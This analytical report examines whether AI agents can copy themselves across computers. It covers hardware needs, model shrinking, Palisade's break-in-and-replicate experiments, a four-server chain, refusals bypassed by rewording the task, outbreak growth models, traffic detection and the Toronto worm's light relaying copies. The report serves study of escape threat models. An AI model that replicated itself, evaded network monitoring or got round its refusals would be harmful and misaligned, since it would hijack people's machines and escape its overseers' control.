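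Cyrus' *GLM 5.2 local hardware requirements*, a collection of user reports, gives speeds of 3 to 5.5 tokens a second for a server with 768 GB of memory and no GPU. These are anecdotes from hobbyists with carefully tuned machines, but they affect the count of suitable hosts, because companies buy servers with that much memory for databases and for running many virtual machines. Such a server could generate 50,000 tokens in three to five hours, which is slow for an agent but not impossibly slow. The agent would also take up most of the memory and processor time, and the owner would probably notice that everything else had slowed down.

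### Open weights can come from a public site

The transfer table assumes that the attacking copy sends the weights, but Zhou and Freeman note that each new host could instead download them from a public hub. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for the model, *GLM-5.2*, shows that standard inference servers download the files automatically when given the model's name.

The attacking copy then sends only its harness and instructions, which are small. Its upload speed no longer matters, and it can start several copies at once without dividing its connection between them. Each new host still has to download at least 372 GB, so the times in the table apply at the speed of that host's connection. A host that already runs GLM-5.2 for its owner doesn't need the download.

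Such a download also looks more ordinary to network defenders than one company server sending a terabyte to another. In its instructions for the two DGX Stations, NVIDIA asks the owner to allow connections to Hugging Face, so the route is already open on some machines of this kind. But according to Tom's Hardware, moving many gigabytes would still make a replicator very easy to detect, and a company that doesn't expect its servers to download models can block the site. Hugging Face could also remove the files, but Z.ai publishes the same weights on ModelScope, and the licence allows anyone to host another copy.

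A newer model can also be more capable without being larger. GLM-5.3 has the same number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but SemiAnalysis reports that it completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, while GLM-5.2 completed 29. Z.ai ran that comparison itself, so it deserves some caution. NVIDIA was offering a 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 for download by November.

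### Closed weights have to be stolen first

A hosted model's weights are not public, so to copy itself, an agent built on such a model would have to break into the developer's systems, find the weights and get them past the security staff.

In RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divide replication into four separate abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many individual components but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. An agent that uses an open-weight model does not need to steal the weights.

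Size protects a closed-weight model much more than an open-weight one, because the developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At 10 Mbit/s, copying out a model as large as GLM-5.2 would take two weeks at 16 bits per weight, or three and a half days if the thief could first reduce it to 4 bits. Developers of the leading hosted models generally don't publish the models' sizes. Once one complete copy has escaped, this protection ends. The thief can put the copy on any server that can hold it, and it spreads under the same constraints as an open-weight model.

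A hosted agent can also install another developer's model, as GPT did with Qwen in Palisade's experiments. The new agent has Qwen's abilities, so further copying depends on whether Qwen can repeat what GPT did.

### Servers run out before time does

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, has warned that a rogue AI could soon copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world, after which nobody could shut it down (Landymore, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). Copying time is a weak objection to this for a model the size of GLM-5.2. Ten doublings at 50 minutes each take a little over eight hours, and they would take less than two days even if breaking in and setting up made each generation five times longer.

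The need for suitable computers is a much stronger objection. Ten doublings require about a thousand hosts. To run the agent at a useful speed, each host must be something like an eight-accelerator server that the agent can reach, break into and keep using while its owner wants it for other work. Servers with plenty of ordinary memory would add to the number of possible hosts, but every generation on them would take hours longer. Faster connections would not increase the number of suitable machines.

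## How far a capable model can be shrunk

GLM-5.2 runs at a useful speed only on servers that few organisations own, so an agent that carried a smaller model could spread to many more machines. Developers shrink models mainly by distillation, which trains a model with fewer parameters to imitate a larger one, and quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Many of the models people run on their own computers are both distilled and quantized.

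### Distillation

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next and then picking one. To distil a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student), developers run the teacher on a big set of prompts and store its answers. They then run the student over the same answers and measure the probability it gives to each token the teacher wrote. Training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to raise that probability, and repeats this over millions of tokens.

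Developers who have the teacher's weights can match its whole list of probabilities instead of only the token it picked. The usual measure of the mismatch is

loss = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne, while the student gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The loss is 0.37, and it falls to zero when the two lists agree. The full list is more informative than the single word because it also shows which wrong answers are nearly right.

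A student model can be trained on the text of a teacher model's answers alone, so people can distil a hosted model without its weights. The student then learns mostly what those answers cover. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be a reason why Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, beats GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remains far behind the leading American models.

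In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek also released the best-known series of distilled models. It made them by training six existing open-weight models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families, on about 800,000 examples produced with R1.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would score 25 percent. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent, and the version trained on R1's answers scored 62 percent. DeepSeek itself reported 71.5 percent for R1, so training on R1's answers closed about three-fifths of the gap. At 4 bits per parameter, the version trained on those answers takes up about 18 GB, compared with 671 GB for R1 at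 8 bits.

In May 2025 DeepSeek repeated the distillation with an updated R1 and a newer Qwen model of only 8 billion parameters. That student scored 61 and needs about 4.4 GB. It roughly matched the score from four months earlier with a file a quarter of the size, partly because the starting model was better.

### Quantization

Quantization divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. Each bit removed roughly doubles the maximum rounding error. If the weights in one block lie between −0.8 and 0.8, 8 bits give 256 values about 0.006 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.003. With 4 bits there are 16 values, about 0.11 apart, and the error can reach 0.05. With 2 bits there are only four values, and the error can reach 0.27, which is larger than many of the weights.

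Engineers generally find an 8-bit model almost indistinguishable from the original and a 4-bit model slightly worse. Below 4 bits, quality drops quickly, and small models usually lose more of it than large ones. Developers mostly publish scores for the unquantized weights, so a replicator carrying a 4-bit copy would probably score a little below the published figures.

Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter for a 4-bit model instead of 0.5, partly because each block of parameters also needs a scaling factor. Real files can be larger. Crawford, a software blogger, gives 55.6 GB for the full Qwen3.6-27B and about 17 GB for the quantized version that most people run, which is about 5 bits per parameter.

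Quantization alone can't make GLM-5.2 small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Even at one bit per parameter, which would ruin it, the model would take up 93 GB, nearly three times the memory of the largest gaming graphics card. A model that fits on such a card must have far fewer parameters.

### What fits on one graphics card

Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits entirely in a gaming card's memory at 4 bits per parameter, alongside the working context and about 2 GB of overhead. The limit was about 27 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, and about 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB and cost under $2,500 in 2025.

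These ceilings assume a context of only 8,000 tokens, which takes 6.6 GB, and agents need a much longer one. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens would take 15 GB, in which case a 27-billion-parameter model would no longer fit even on the larger card. Developers can store the context more compactly, so the limit isn't strict, but context overflow was already a common cause of failure in Palisade's tests, which ran on much bigger chips.

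Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. The *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (Meta, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, distilled from the larger Muse Spark and built for "autonomous agentic tasks on consumer hardware". Meta also supplies quantized versions, and at 4 bits the weights take up about 16 GB. According to Hugging Face (2026), the common inference servers supported the model from the day of its release, and its licence lets anyone redistribute it. Muse Glimmer therefore comes with most of what a self-copying agent would have to assemble, because people want to run agents on their own machines.

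Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is slightly smaller and scores much higher. The table compares them with two large open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Z.ai reported the score of 81.0 for GLM-5.2. The other scores come from Alibaba's Qwen team, which published one set for its 27-billion-parameter model and another for the largest model in the same family.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest practical hardware | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
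|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | server with eight of the newest accelerators | 86.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | server with eight older accelerators | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | one gaming card | 73.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | one gaming card | 51.7 |

The smaller Qwen model has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as the larger one and fails about twice as many tasks, 27 percent compared with 13 percent. That is a modest loss in performance for such a large reduction in size, although the figures come from Alibaba itself and the two sets of tests may have differed in their details.

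Muse Glimmer trails Qwen3.8-27B by 21 points at nearly the same size, so training matters at least as much as the number of parameters. Alibaba Cloud claims that Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier release, beats the company's previous open-weight flagship, which had 397 billion parameters, on every major coding benchmark. The smaller model isn't faster, however, because it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, while the flagship, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 17 billion.

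### How long ability takes to reach smaller machines

The strongest models are usually hosted, and open-weight models match them some months later. Epoch AI measures this delay on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The delay averaged four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. It is six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the older leader, rather than fall within the margin of error.

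Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret, which suggests that their developers train partly towards the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, estimates the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. It speculates that the gap is wider still in real work. It also notes that the measured gap may be too large, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower their scores.

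The closest measurement of break-in ability is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

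AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was not the leading model even then. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

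Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, puts the lag at 5.7 months. The length of cyber task that the best models could manage was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long at any given time.

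These delays are all for large models that need a data-centre server. For hardware a person might own, the best measurement is from August 2025, when Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. The small models were 6.3 to 12.4 months behind, depending on the benchmark. The longest lag was on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests.

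More recent scores roughly fit that range. Qwen3.8-27B appeared at least six months after Claude Opus 4.6. In Alibaba's comparison, it scores higher than Opus on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks (61.7 against 53.4), but lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (73.0 against 78.2). The SWE-bench Pro comparison is less reliable because, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, its Opus figure is an officially reported score, while the other figures come from Alibaba's own runs.

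### Why the delays do not add up to a forecast

Epoch AI measured the 6-to-12-month lag for gaming cards from the best models of any kind, so it already includes the four-month delay to open weights. Adding the two delays to predict that a home computer will match today's best hosted model in 10 to 16 months would count the four months twice.

Correcting the calculation still wouldn't give a date for a small self-copying agent, because two models can get the same benchmark score without being equally capable. Hunyuan-4B, a Chinese model released in August 2025 with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the 60 scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, Hunyuan-4B scored 52 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.

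Small differences in reliability per step become much larger over long tasks. If copying takes 30 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 74 percent of attempts, while one at 95 percent completes 21 percent. The true difference is smaller because real agents can notice a mistake and try again, but AISI's results also show a wider gap on the 32-step network than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

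The best models and the targets also change during the delay. In April 2026 two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. AISI says it can't predict from its measurements whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Defenders can use the stronger hosted models to find and fix security holes, so today's easy targets may be gone by the time a gaming card can run a model as good as today's best.

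Some security holes will still be open. Slammer spread through one that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. A patch can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Forecasts for small models differ partly because they concern different abilities. At a 2026 engineering conference, Osman predicted that a 32 GB card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within roughly 18 months, which he considers a conservative estimate (AI Engineer, 2026). Zhou and Freeman give an earlier date, the end of 2026, but it applies only to their simplified copying tests.

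### Reach against ability

The size argument rests on a trade-off, since smaller models can run on more computers but are less able to break into them. Running a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter requires reading about 2 GB from memory for each token, so an ordinary desktop could generate up to 25 tokens a second. Nearly every computer therefore has the hardware to host such a model, but no released model of that size comes close to GLM-5.2 at long tasks.

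How the two sides of the trade-off balance depends on how many new copies each copy makes before the machine's owner removes it:

R = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

An outbreak grows only if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1. In an invented example, a large model succeeds in half its attempts and has 1,000 suitable hosts, while a small one succeeds in 2 percent and has ten million. If owners remove each copy after ten attempts, the large model makes five new copies per host and fills its 1,000 machines. The small one makes 0.2 and dies out almost at once, despite having 10,000 times as many suitable hosts. If owners remove each copy only after 100 attempts, the small model makes two copies per host and can spread to millions of machines.

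A larger number of suitable hosts does not help a replicator whose R is below 1, but a modest improvement in ability, or owners who respond more slowly, can lift it above 1. Slammer could spread even though only about one packet in 57,000 succeeded, because it could send 4,000 packets a second. An agent's attempts take much more computation. An RTX 4090 reads its memory at about 1,000 GB a second, which limits a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to about 74 tokens a second. If each attempt takes 50,000 tokens, as assumed earlier, 100 attempts would keep the card busy for about 19 hours, and someone who uses the computer for games would probably notice.

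### Whether a better harness makes up the difference

Some researchers dispute the trade-off, arguing that a good harness can supply what a small model lacks. It can provide reference material so the model doesn't need to memorise it, run tested tools so the model doesn't have to invent commands, and restart a failed step. A small model can store less of what it learned in training, so reference material ought to help it more than it helps a larger one. The University of Toronto worm is the main experimental evidence for this, and in Palisade's tests a 27-billion-parameter model beat a larger one.

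Results from AISI and Lyptus Research also offer some support. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what open-weight models can do, because it didn't adjust its set-up to suit them. In the Lyptus study, raising the token allowance for GPT-5.3 Codex, a hosted model, from two million to ten million, without changing the model itself, increased the length of tasks it could complete from 3.1 hours of human work to 10.5.

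The harness can't explain all the differences between models' scores. According to DataNorth, Alibaba ran the models in its 27-billion-parameter comparison through the same harness, apart from that one Opus score, and Muse Glimmer still finished 21 points behind a model of its own size. The difference between those two comes from the models themselves. A better harness also helps large models, so the gap between large and small may stay as wide as before. But a small model is enough for a replicator if it gets R above 1.

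It is also unclear how much of a small model's weakness comes from missing knowledge. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of AISI's network attack and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. A harness can easily supply a missing fact, but it is harder for a harness to correct a model that misjudges its own progress. Reference material also has to fit in the context, and a 24 GB card has little memory left for it.

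## Palisade Research: agents that copy a model onto GPU servers

Benchmark scores give only a rough idea of whether a model can copy itself to another machine. Researchers began testing this directly in late 2024, at first without requiring agents to break into a machine. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents to create and run a separate copy of themselves. The agents already had access to everything they needed, so most of the work was copying files, starting programs and fixing errors. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports success in more than half of the trials with two models. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai, Fan and colleagues tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded. Some used models of only 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer.

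The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, by Black and colleagues, covered more of the process but never asked a model to do all the steps in a row. It had 20 families of tasks spread over the four abilities described earlier. On 15 of the 20, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous, since an agent that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent tries.

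AISI later reported that success on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, figures that Air and colleagues cite. These were controlled tests, so the result doesn't mean that 60 percent of attempts would work against real servers with people defending them. AISI also saw no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

### What Palisade asked the agents to do

Palisade's May 2026 study tested whether agents could break into a machine and copy a model onto it in the same run. In most runs, Air and colleagues set up two containers, which are sealed-off environments that behave much like separate computers, on one GPU server. One held the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single planted flaw, such as a faulty login check or a form that trusted whatever a visitor typed. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get login details for the server itself,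 take control of the server, move a model onto it and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

Each run started with a single written instruction that named the target but not its security flaw. The instruction for the open-weight models also told the agent to launch a second agent to do the copying, so that the second agent could start with an empty context. Because the agents were instructed to copy a model, the study measures whether they can do it and provides little evidence about whether they would try unprompted.

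The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as a stand-in for their own weights, and Air and colleagues treat those runs as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. This is a reasonable test of moving and starting a large model, but the copies have Qwen's abilities, which matters a lot for the simulator Palisade built on these results.

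### Breaking in was the easy part

The table follows each model through three stages, as a share of the runs in which it did not refuse the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
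| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The most quoted result is the rise from 6 to 81 percent between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School told Live Science that the "genuinely new" part was this trajectory. Palisade's researchers link it to progress in both hacking and coding, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The table supports only the coding explanation. Opus 4 broke in every time, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse. The newer model was better at copying the 119 GB model to the other machine and installing the software to run it. Hacking ability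 would presumably matter too against harder targets, but these were too easy to show it.

Moving a large model was an obstacle for the best hosted models of 2025. Opus 4 transferred the weights between containers after only 8 of its 36 break-ins, and GPT-5 after 20 of 45, even though the containers were on one server and a direct copy didn't have to cross an outside network. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was succeeding after all 35 of its break-ins.

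The two most successful Qwen models failed at different stages. Qwen3.6-27B moved its weights after 27 of its 28 break-ins but started the model only 16 times. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took control of the target 30 times, but in half of those runs the second agent, which was supposed to do the copying, never started.

The 33 and 19 percent success rates (16 of 48 and 9 of 47) are weak evidence that the smaller model is the better replicator. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine, and the models also ran in different harnesses. The result does show that a model of 27 billion parameters can complete the whole sequence on a single A100 accelerator, at least against easy targets. Once it gained access, it produced a working copy 57 percent of the time, fairly close to the 70 percent that the Fudan team measured for a 32-billion-parameter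 Qwen model that started with access. In October, on different tests, Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

Air and colleagues describe the 27-billion-parameter result as within reach of consumer hardware, because the model is below the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI calculated for an RTX 5090. This overstates the evidence, because Epoch AI's limit assumes 4-bit weights and a short context, while Palisade's agents had an 80 GB chip and some of them still ran out of context. The study includes no runs on a gaming card.

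### Refusals

The percentages exclude many refusals. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined the task in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, Qwen's success rate falls to 7 percent and GPT-5.4's to 15 percent. Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs, still has a success rate of 72 percent.

Which figures to use depends on who is behind the copying. The higher figures apply to someone building a worm from an open-weight model, who can remove its refusals with further training. Air and colleagues also found that rewording the task could get round refusals. For an agent that nobody has altered, refusals could matter a lot, because a copy that declines to continue ends its branch of the chain. Refusal rates also varied widely. The 122-billion-parameter model never refused in one later round of tests, but in the next it refused 327 times out of 421, apparently because of the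 target's name.

### Copies that make copies

A worm needs its copies to make further copies. To test whether the model's copies could do this, Palisade saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed itself, then started new runs from that state against a different target. The success rate fell from 19 percent in the first round to 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third.

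The drop came after the break-ins, as the share that ended in a working model fell from 30 percent in the first round to 9 and then 7. The break-ins themselves succeeded more often, in 94 and 96 percent of runs in the later rounds compared with 64 percent in the first, probably because the later flaws were easier for the model to exploit. The reason for the drop is unclear. The later set-ups may have been harder to reproduce because an agent had improvised them, while the researchers had set up the first machine themselves. If so, long chains of copies would be hard to sustain, since each copy would inherit the messy set-up of the one before, but two declining figures are not enough to tell.

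Palisade also tested a chain of copies across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80 GB GPU. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the Canadian server and then left it alone. At each hop, the agent found a different flaw, took control of the next server, copied its weights, harness and instruction there, and launched a new copy to continue the chain. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

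This is the most worm-like behaviour in the study, but it comes from a single run. If each hop had the one-in-three success rate that the model had in the container tests, only about one chain in 27 would complete all three hops. The agents also didn't have to look for the next server, because the researchers had given every machine an address-book entry that pointed the name in the instruction at the next target.

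Air and colleagues don't report how the 54 minutes divide between hacking, copying and setting up, but rough estimates are possible. The full Qwen3.6-27B takes up 55.6 GB, so if the agents moved it at full size, each transfer would take about seven and a half minutes at 1 Gbit/s. An A100 can generate at most about 36 tokens a second from weights of that size, so writing the 50,000 tokens assumed earlier would take at least 23 minutes. Installing the inference server and loading the model would add more time. On a fast connection, the transfer is therefore a small part of each hop, and a smaller file would hardly speed the agent up. At 200 Mbit/s, the transfer would take 37 minutes and be the longest step. Servers in data centres usually have connections closer to 1 Gbit/s, but these were sending files between continents, which may have been slower.

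### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade published a simulator that uses the measured success rates and times to model a whole outbreak. According to The Decoder, a simulated Opus agent produces 13,000 replicas within 12 hours. Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes 13.7 doublings, so the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes. This is somewhat faster than Mirai, which doubled every 76 minutes, and about 500 times slower than Slammer, which doubled about every 6 seconds.

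The number is easy to reproduce. If every copy makes one attempt after another, each attempt takes a time T and succeeds with probability p, and nobody removes any copies, then after a time t

copies = (1 + p)^(t ÷ T)

If p is 0.81 and T is 45 minutes, the midpoint of the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade measured, 12 hours allow 16 attempts. Since 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,000, this calculation is enough to reproduce the headline figure, though the simulator may work differently.

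The 13,000 figure assumes that p is 0.81, which is true only if each new copy is as good as Opus 4.6, but the copies that Opus made in the experiment ran Qwen. With the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, the same formula gives about 100 copies after 12 hours. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's first-round rate it gives 16, and with its third-round rate only two or three. The 13,000 figure therefore applies only to a model that nobody has released, with Opus 4.6's skill at this task and weights that anyone can copy. The lag between hosted and open-weight models suggests that such a model could appear within a year of Opus 4.6.

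Because the formula compounds, it is also very sensitive to p. Raising the success rate from 33 to 81 percent, a factor of about two and a half, multiplies the number of copies by about 130.

### When GPU servers are rare

The simulator also assumes that targets never run out. The growth equation for worms shows what happens when they do. If there are N suitable hosts and the outbreak starts with one copy, the number of copies after a time t is

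I = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × e^(−βt))

When β is set to match the 53-minute doubling time, a pool of 1,000 suitable hosts holds about 930 copies after 12 hours instead of 13,000. With 100 hosts, the copies occupy 90 of them in under nine hours, leaving only about 10 for new copies.

Even this estimate is too favorable to the agent, because the equation leaves out the time it takes to find a target. Palisade's agents already had the name of their target. Suppose that finding a reachable GPU server with a usable flaw takes ten hours, an invented figure that could easily be much higher. Each attempt then takes ten hours and 45 minutes, so an agent as good as Opus 4.6 makes only one attempt in its first 12 hours, and the expected number of copies is 1.8. Reaching a thousand copies would take a little over five days, assuming there were a thousand such servers to find and nobody noticed.

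Low success rates limit a replicator less than the scarcity of suitable GPU servers does. A copy that survives for one day and makes an attempt every 45 minutes makes 32 attempts. At a 6 percent success rate, that produces about two new copies, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. Most of Palisade's later-round failures came after the agent had taken control of the server, so it might be able to try again on the same machine. But retrying will not get a 119 GB model running on a server that has no GPU.

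The GPU also needs enough free memory. The rented servers ran only a small web application, so their GPUs were idle. A company that pays for an 80 GB GPU normally uses it, and if its own model already fills most of the memory, a 56 GB copy won't fit. The agent could shut down the company's model to make room, but that would quickly draw attention. This further reduces the number of suitable hosts, and neither the simulator nor the experiments account for it.

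### The traffic, measured against the files

O'Reilly's objection was that a 100 GB transfer for every hacked machine would be very hard to hide. His round number is fair for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at 119 GB, and about twice too large for Qwen3.6-27B. A copy that sends its weights to one new host every hour would send the following on average:

| Payload | Size | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 264 Mbit/s |
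| Qwen3.6-27B, full size | 55.6 GB | 124 Mbit/s |
| Qwen3.6-27B, quantized | about 17 GB | 38 Mbit/s |

The last figure is about what seven or eight high-definition video streams use, and an office might well miss it during a quiet evening shift. But any competent monitoring should catch a steady 264 Mbit/s from a machine that normally sends very little. Palisade didn't test the quantized version, which would be harder to detect but might also be less capable.

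Air and colleagues accept that defenders could in principle detect the copying by looking for large transfers, odd GPU use, new inference servers or network scanning. They doubt that this would work well in practice, partly because the agents used several tools to move the files and set up each new machine differently. That variety would defeat a rule that looks for one particular program but not one that counts bytes, though counting bytes is of little use on GPU servers, where transfers of this size are routine.

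To make the last 6,500 of the simulator's 13,000 copies in 53 minutes, the replicas would have to send a combined total of about 2 terabits a second, roughly 12 times Slammer's peak. Each sender would contribute only about 300 Mbit/s, which a data-centre connection can carry, so congestion wouldn't slow the outbreak as it slowed Slammer. Network operators would surely notice that much traffic, though. A large model can perhaps spread to a few dozen machines unnoticed, but hardly to thousands in an afternoon.

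### Will the barriers last?

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and none of the protections a real company might use, such as a firewall for web traffic, limits on repeated requests or software that detects intruders. Each application also stored login details for the machine it ran on. Real applications rarely do this, so an intruder would normally need to take further steps to control the server. They did not test whether an agent could find its own targets. However, they used general-purpose harnesses and didn't train any model for the task, and they think a specialized harness or such training might raise the success rates.

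The paper, co-written by Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, also argues that the obstacles are temporary. Capable models are getting smaller while the number of installed GPUs is growing, and it argues that both trends enlarge the pool of possible hosts. According to The Decoder, the researchers think open-weight models will probably soon match the hosted models that now find serious flaws in large numbers.

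The argument about smaller models is the better supported of the two. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced working copies in 13 percent of runs, while its predecessor, with the same number of parameters, produced none. Neither needed more than one A100. The growth in GPUs is harder to interpret. A new accelerator adds a suitable host only if an intruder can reach the machine, break into it and find its memory free, and many new chips go to large data centres with professional security teams. Patching could also shrink the pool of suitable hosts, and The Decoder notes that the researchers expect defenders to use AI agents for it.

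Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reports the researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer would achieve little once working copies existed elsewhere. Palisade calls an outbreak that crosses borders a jurisdictional nightmare. The four servers in its own chain were a milder case, because they belonged to three commercial providers that could each have switched off their machines without going to court. Providers that rent out GPUs by the hour also have strong reason to track which ones are in use.

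## The University of Toronto worm: light copies that share a few GPUs

In Palisade's tests, every new copy needed a machine that could run its model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), from Nicolas Papernot's group at the University of Toronto, describes a prototype that removes this requirement for most machines. The worm installs a model only where it finds a suitable GPU. Elsewhere it installs only the harness, which sends model requests to an infected machine with a suitable GPU. The paper, published in June 2026, had not yet passed peer review, and the researchers withheld the model's name and parts of the harness to keep the paper from being used as a blueprint.

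### Two kinds of copy

When the worm takes over a machine with a large enough GPU, it tries to start its own inference server there. A copy on a laptop or camera instead sends the output of each command to a GPU machine and runs the command it gets back. This light copy can attack other machines as a full copy does, as long as it can reach a model.

The questions and answers are text, so they take up little bandwidth. Assuming an attack needs 300 requests of 20,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, the light copy sends about 24 MB. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model took up more than 2,000 times as much. O'Reilly's objection that moving 100 GB for every hacked machine is noisy therefore applies only to the few copies that bring a model.

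A light copy doesn't need a direct connection to the GPU machine. In the main tests, each copy sent its requests to the copy that had infected it, which passed them on in turn, and the answers came back by the same route.

Mirai also left the demanding work to other machines, but those were a few servers that the attacker ran and defenders could disconnect. In the Toronto design, infected GPU machines do the demanding work. If one becomes overloaded or disappears, the harness is supposed to redirect requests to another.

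The worm can spread to any vulnerable machine that can run the harness, but the much smaller number of GPU machines determines how many attacks the worm can work on at once. As a result, it can't operate until it finds a more powerful machine, according to the Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story.

### Twenty machines in a week

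The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on larger servers. Twenty stood in for ordinary Linux servers and workstations, four were Windows servers, and five were Linux machines designated as GPU hosts. The other four imitated a printer, a camera, a home gateway and an industrial sensor. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness, either a published software flaw or a mistake such as a reused password.

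The worm used one open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the researchers didn't train it further. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days without human help and started with a single copy of the worm, which had no information about the network.

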